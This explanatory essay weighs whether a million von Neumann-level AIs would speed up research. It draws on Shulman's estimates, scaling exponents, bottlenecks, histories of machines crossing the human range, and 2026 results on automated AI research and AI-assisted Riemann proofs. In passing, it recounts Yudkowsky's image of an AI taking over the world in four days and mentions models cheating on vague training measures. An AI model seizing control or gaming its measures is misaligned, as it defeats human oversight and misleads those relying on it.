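Carl Shulman's version of the argument requires AIs only as capable as the best humans. In 2023 he told Patel that low tens of thousands of people were designing AI chips at Nvidia, more than 70,000 worked at the manufacturer TSMC, and thousands or tens of thousands did AI research. Factories were making tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. If each chip ran an AI as good as the best humans, he estimated it would do the work of at least 40 existing workers, so a workforce of tens of thousands would become one of hundreds of millions. Working all 168 hours of the week accounts for a factor of about four, and the remaining factor of ten has to come from greater skill, education and focus. Shulman concluded that an intelligence explosion would start well before this point, with weaker AIs.

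He also cited evidence on whether such a workforce could keep progress accelerating. While computing power per dollar rose a millionfold, the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so each doubling required only about 16% more researchers than the one before. If the researchers were AIs, each doubling of computing power would provide 100% more of them. Shulman added that the ratio had probably become less favourable as chips approached physical limits, and that any other input to the work could become a bottleneck.

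In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes the supply of outstanding AI researchers growing quickly from 10,000 to 10 million or more, because AI researchers could be so cheap to run. A human brain runs on 20 watts, which takes a fraction of a cent's worth of electricity an hour, and Shulman asks what would happen if computers became as efficient. An AI that did $100-an-hour work for all 8,760 hours of the year would produce $876,000 of work. Capturing 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 50,000 such AIs per person. Shulman valued their work at more than $50 billion per person a year, though 50,000 times $876,000 is about $44 billion.

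These are today's prices, and nobody would pay them for labour that had become so plentiful. Shulman himself points out that computers now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the clerks who once did it for a living, but that arithmetic is not worth billions of times the clerks' wages, because the other things needed to use it did not grow to match. He estimates that a doubling of computing has historically brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects AI to escape this problem once it can do nearly every job, because doubling every kind of worker is like doubling a country's population, which can double its output once it has built the factories and equipment to match. A million von Neumanns who could do only theory would be much more like the arithmetic, because the other things needed to use their work would not have grown with it.

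### What each extra copy adds

Economists often assume that research output grows as the number of researchers, *N*, raised to a power λ (lambda). Charles Jones put this exponent into a model of economic growth in 1995 to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1, twice as many people get twice as much done. Lower values mean that they increasingly get in each other's way. For a million copies the choice of λ makes a very large difference:

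| Output grows as | Output of a million copies (one copy = 1) | Gain from doubling to two million |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| *N*<sup>0.75</sup> | 31,600 | 68% |
| *N*<sup>0.5</sup> | 1,000 | 41% |
| 1 + log<sub>2</sub> *N* | 21 | 5% |

The last row is one way to quantify Yudkowsky's disappointing scenario. For Shulman's thousandfold increase in AI researchers, λ = 0.5 gives about 32 times the output and λ = 0.75 about 178 times.

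The value of λ is not settled even for human scientists. Yudkowsky thought that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with their number, because the world did not seem to change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in scientists. Problems may have become harder, or discoveries may have to come one after another, and either explanation would apply to AIs too. Other possible explanations would not apply to AIs, such as old scientists refusing to give up their theories, or organizations having room for only a few people who are allowed to matter. Yudkowsky favoured explanations of this kind, while admitting that the sociology of science was not his field. Shulman's figures for chips do not settle the value of λ, because the industry might have needed 18 times the effort either because the problems got harder or because the extra researchers added less.

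Yudkowsky had another reason to think that humans combine their abilities badly. He argued that because von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average, seven billion human brains have enough computing power for at least seven billion von Neumanns in telepathic contact. Such a group would plainly achieve more than our civilization does. If copies of an AI can pass complete skills to one another, λ should be higher for them. But identical minds with the same information will tend to have the same idea first, so somebody would have to give them different work.

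### Thirty von Neumanns compared with what

The same calculation helps interpret the claim that a machine might be worth thirty von Neumanns. If λ = 0.5, thirty von Neumanns working with no one else get about 5.5 times as much done as one, so the machine must be about 5.5 times as productive as he was. If the thirty instead join a community of a thousand scientists, and each counts as ten of the others, the community grows to the equivalent of 1,300 scientists and its output rises by 14%. A machine that raised the community's output by 14% would also be "worth thirty von Neumanns", though 14% sounds far less dramatic.

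The researcher who proposed these two comparisons added a third, between a hundred superintelligences and 3,000 von Neumanns. If output grows as a power of *N*, the answer is the same as in the first comparison. The answer differs under the logarithmic rule, where a hundred machines, each able to match thirty von Neumanns, would outproduce the 3,000 by more than three to one. At that scale, better minds add much more than extra copies.

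Claims about "a million von Neumanns" need to state whom they are being compared with. When someone predicted on a forum that a team of a million von Neumann-level AIs would build the first superintelligence, a critic replied that by then everyone on Earth would have thousands of weaker AIs working for them, so the million would be a tiny minority. Another reader pointed out that a chess grandmaster can easily beat ten mediocre players at once, so how much numbers matter depends on the contest.

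### Work that cannot be hurried

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with nine spent on thinking and one on experiments that nobody can speed up. If the thinking were ten times as fast, the project would take 1.9 years, and if it were a hundred times as fast, 1.09 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the year of experiments, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The same limit applies if the extra thinking comes from a million copies of von Neumann.

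How much extra thinking would speed up research varies by field. Yudkowsky suggested judging this by which laboratories close at night. Particle accelerators and large telescopes run around the clock because physicists and astronomers are short of machine time, so astronomers who worked twice as fast would still have to wait for telescopes. Most laboratories shut when their researchers go home, which suggests that their progress is limited more by thinking than by equipment. Pure mathematics, where von Neumann did much of his best work, hardly needs experiments.

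The share of the project spent on experiments can also change. If better planning halved the experiments in the ten-year project, the limit would rise to twentyfold. Yudkowsky expected fast-thinking AIs to invest heavily in faster instruments, though building them would take time. He compared such AIs to a high-speed civilization in a box with slow internet access. He joked that one of them might take over the world in four days and complain that it had waited twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive.

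Copies of von Neumann doing AI research would run on the same chips as their experiments, so a laboratory that used all its chips for the copies would have none left to test their ideas. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that DeepMind had still been spending more on salaries than on computing for experiments, but that computing's share had recently grown a lot.

Data could be another bottleneck. In November 2026 a critic told Patel that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat on, and that this needs data. Patel replied that there are plenty of hard measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also cited a study he had commissioned of models' initial training on large bodies of text, which found that better data explained more of the progress between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. The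 improvements came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do and copies of them could do too. This answers the objection about data better than the one about computing, since the study itself used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, perhaps as much as $100,000.

Three days later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs make perhaps ten years of progress in six months by finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for much confidence and gave such a singularity a 10–20% chance within three years. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is still sooner than in an earlier interview with Patel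 that opened with the claim that human-level AI was three decades away.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to "melt away relatively quickly". But this assumes that the automated researchers can find large enough improvements with the chips they have, which Erdil doubts. The two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to require a plan.

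Even if the research goes quickly, people still have to put the results to use. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, whereas those who expect superintelligence soon think it will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. One forecast Williams cites is a century of technological progress in a decade, the same tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicted for biology.

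## How long machines took to pass from average to best human performance

If the village idiot and Einstein are as close in intelligence as Yudkowsky drew them, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range should soon reach the top. Machines have now crossed that range at many tasks, but at chess they took about half a century.

### Games and images

Katja Grace collected much of the evidence. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players before they got past Garry Kasparov. Backgammon programs had needed about two. AI Impacts (2020) then published separate histories of five tasks:

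| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

These times depend heavily on the chosen start and end points. Human Go ranks run from 30 kyu, a beginner, up to ninth professional dan. The first Go program dates from 1968, but nobody knows how well it played, and early programs had no ratings because they did not enter human tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore relies on informed guesses from the programmer behind a successful Go program and from a Go wiki. These guesses place programs above the level of a human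 beginner by 1987, and perhaps well before.

The date when programs reached the level of the best human Go players is more certain. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Under standard rating formulas, the new version would be Ke Jie's equal even if the May version could beat him only 11% of the time.

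Other starting points give very different answers. In 1997 the best Go program beat an eleven-year-old, with an 11-stone handicap in the program's favour. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on even terms, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Programs therefore took over thirty years to reach the top from a beginner's level, about nineteen years from the win over the child, and six months from the level of the weakest professional. The first figure is the most relevant to the argument about von Neumann, since it starts nearest to an average person. But much of the distance between a beginner and Ke Jie is practice, which the argument leaves out, and the beginner could cover a lot of that distance without a better brain.

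The ImageNet figure has the opposite problem, because it covers a narrow range of ability. Both endpoints are ordinary people, one of whom has practised sorting pictures into the test's thousand categories, and nobody devotes a lifetime to this as people do to chess. The three years machines took to cross that range are therefore weak evidence of how long a machine would need to get from the level of an average person to that of a genius.

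Grace saw no reason to expect a general AI to cross the human range faster just because it was general. If it combined many narrow skills, each moving slowly through that range at a different time, its overall performance would move slowly too. Her one reason for doubt was that an AI might gain more from added hardware than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points on the Elo rating scale with each doubling of hardware. She estimated very roughly, from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling a human brain would add 300 points. If the whole human range is about 2,000 points, a chess program would need 33 to 67 doublings to cross it through hardware alone, while a system that scaled like a brain would need about seven. Whether an AI would scale like a brain was an open question in 2015.

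### Alexander's reconciliations

Scott Alexander had believed Yudkowsky's view and used the six months in Go to support it, but Grace's longer histories persuaded him that there was something to explain. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) considered several explanations, starting with mutational load. He thought it might account for differences between people, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

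Alexander suggested that brains may not be built for chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be using his brain in the same indirect way, while a good one has found a way to use more of it directly. In that case, the worst human players are close to the worst possible players, and the human range at chess covers nearly the whole scale. Alexander raised driving as an objection to his own idea. Brains evolved to recognise objects and steer around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

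Another explanation is that a machine can be better than people at some parts of a task and worse at others. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. Such a machine spends years "in the human range" only in the sense that its strengths and weaknesses average out there. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers, answering a related puzzle, gave what is probably much of the reason. People only arrange contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

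Alexander thought the best explanation for the data was that the human range really is wide. He made up a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is three quarters of the distance from zero to Einstein. An AI project starting from zero and gaining four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in five years, the average person in twenty-five and Einstein in fifty.

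The numbers are only an illustration, and Alexander had little evidence for them beyond brain sizes. In one sample of 46 men, the largest brain exceeded the smallest by about as much as the smallest exceeded a chimpanzee's. He also saw that a wide range is only partly reassuring. If evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a bigger hydrogen bomb mostly needs more hydrogen.

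### Language models on a human scale

Unlike chess programs, language models can attempt almost any test, so they can be compared with people more generally. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to do this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each AI model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the known scores. It can therefore compare models that never took the same test. The lab added groups of people as though they were models, using human scores from published studies. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, people with or studying for PhDs in the relevant subject scored 70 to 81%, and equally qualified people from other subjects scored 22%.

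| Group | Capability score | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Close in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast: October 2027 |

On this scale, domain experts are 1.99 points above the average human, and top performers are another 1.99 points above the experts. A model that had just matched the experts was therefore only halfway from the average person to the best. Models took two to three years to go from average to expert level. The forecast extends that trend in a straight line, which implies about as long again to reach the level of top performers. Going from average to top performance would then take around five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess.

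Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. The two equal steps of 1.99 may therefore represent very different amounts of improvement. The dates in the table are largely unaffected, because they depend only on whether a model scored higher than a group. But the objection undermines the straight-line forecast, which assumes that the points are evenly spaced.

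The top tier, which stands in for von Neumann on this scale, has a more basic weakness. Most groups have only two to four scores, and the top tier has two. One is a leading player's 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and the other is a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's 90% on the MATH benchmark. The medallist's score covers all of MATH, but the lab entered it as a score on the hardest level, which probably makes the top tier look harder to reach than it is.

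The trend has also changed since the lab drew its line. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index since October 2025 had run at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the earlier rate, the top tier was 24 months away in October 2025. Doubling the rate would put the crossing in October 2026, with a plausible range from about June 2026 to April 2027. This is a rough calculation about one company's models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

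A reader of the lab's results objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so models cannot have passed them in any ordinary sense. The lab replied that its claim covered only well-defined technical questions. It had left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests that were easy for people but had been hard for models. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. This happened because researchers had mostly tested average people on common sense and experts on hard science, and the lab used a single scale on which tests that were difficult for AI counted as difficult for everyone.

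At the end of August 2026 the lab published a version with four scales instead of one, and the answer now varied a great deal with the ability:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had very probably passed every human group, the top performers included. Much of this is breadth of recall. On one chemistry test the human experts scored 43% and the best model 81%.
- On agentic work, meaning long tasks that take many steps, the best models were just reaching the skilled generalist. The trend would take them past a committee of experts by the middle of 2027.
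- On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, and would pass the top performers around the middle of 2028.

The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest models, so it can't be used to rate them. The other three scales are very uncertain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and had to tell its program in advance that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Four of its ten runs put the human groups in different places, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on puzzles. Even so, the results are good support for Alexander's idea of uneven sub-abilities. A single date for "passing the average human" depends partly on which tests go into the average.

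### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 someone wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky's chart, which shows a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and put the error down partly to youthful idealism. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, posted the reply on LessWrong. He had long regarded the chart as the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being very wrong about AI, and thought they had never publicly faced up to it.

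Adam Scholl then objected that the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above Einstein, and that recent AI has no bearing on that. Shlegeris agreed at once, called himself sloppy and withdrew the charge. But Yudkowsky told Shlegeris that he didn't need to withdraw it, and confirmed that he had meant he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He conceded nothing in the exchange about the room above Einstein.

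He conceded only about five years for the passage, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and wrote that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him on the subject, presumably his disagreement with Christiano over how soon an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. That is fair, but five years is still much longer than he had once expected. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had predicted a local jump to something far smarter than anything else, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

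Others in the discussion thought that language models were the wrong test. One argued that the models had quickly reached roughly human level because they learn by imitating human writing, and that their progress had then become very slow because writing by very clever people is scarce. An AI that learned in some other way, they added, might still pass through the human range without slowing. Another participant replied that measured performance had not slowed. Developments since then favor the second participant's view.

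### The autumn of 2026

METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task, counted in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, this horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon is of little use for comparing models with von Neumann, because it is based on how long skilled people take to finish a task, and his reputation rests on work that they could not have finished at all.

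Mathematics offers a more direct comparison, because it has a public stock of problems that no one has solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. The quasi version limits the error to *x* raised to some fixed power smaller than 1. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one.

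Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that a computer checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof on November 21.

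These proofs give a rough estimate of how long AI took to cross the human range in mathematics. If it reached the level of the village idiot in 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested, it took another two to two and a half years to prove what no mathematician had managed to prove in 167 years. It took sixteen months from olympiad gold in July 2025, which is the level of the world's best school students. Alexander once illustrated a very fast takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Actual progress was much slower than that, but about twenty times faster than in chess. Taking fifty years as the normal time for crossing the human range would have produced a badly wrong forecast for mathematics.

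Whether the machines have passed von Neumann depends on how one defines his gift. If it was the ability to settle questions that defeat other people, they have passed him, at least when a mathematician guides them. In number theory, one of his weak subjects, they have beaten specialists who knew far more about it than he did. It is harder to tell how far they have passed him, since a solver only slightly better than everyone else can solve many open problems.

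The quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it draws on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This does not count against the machines, because much of von Neumann's work would also fit that description. An admirer of Grothendieck, who was known for introducing new concepts, might be less impressed.

But Halmos admired von Neumann most for his clarity, and by that standard the Riemann proof is almost the opposite of his work. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why. A person or a later model may well find a short proof inside the long one. Number theorists have already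 begun to make sense of the quasi-Riemann proof.

Models lag most clearly in judgement. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by having a computer check the answers, but a computer cannot check, at least not quickly, whether a research question was worth asking.

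Some forecasters expect this gap to close soon as well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) ask when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. An AI that met this standard would need to choose good questions as well as answer them, though only about AI.
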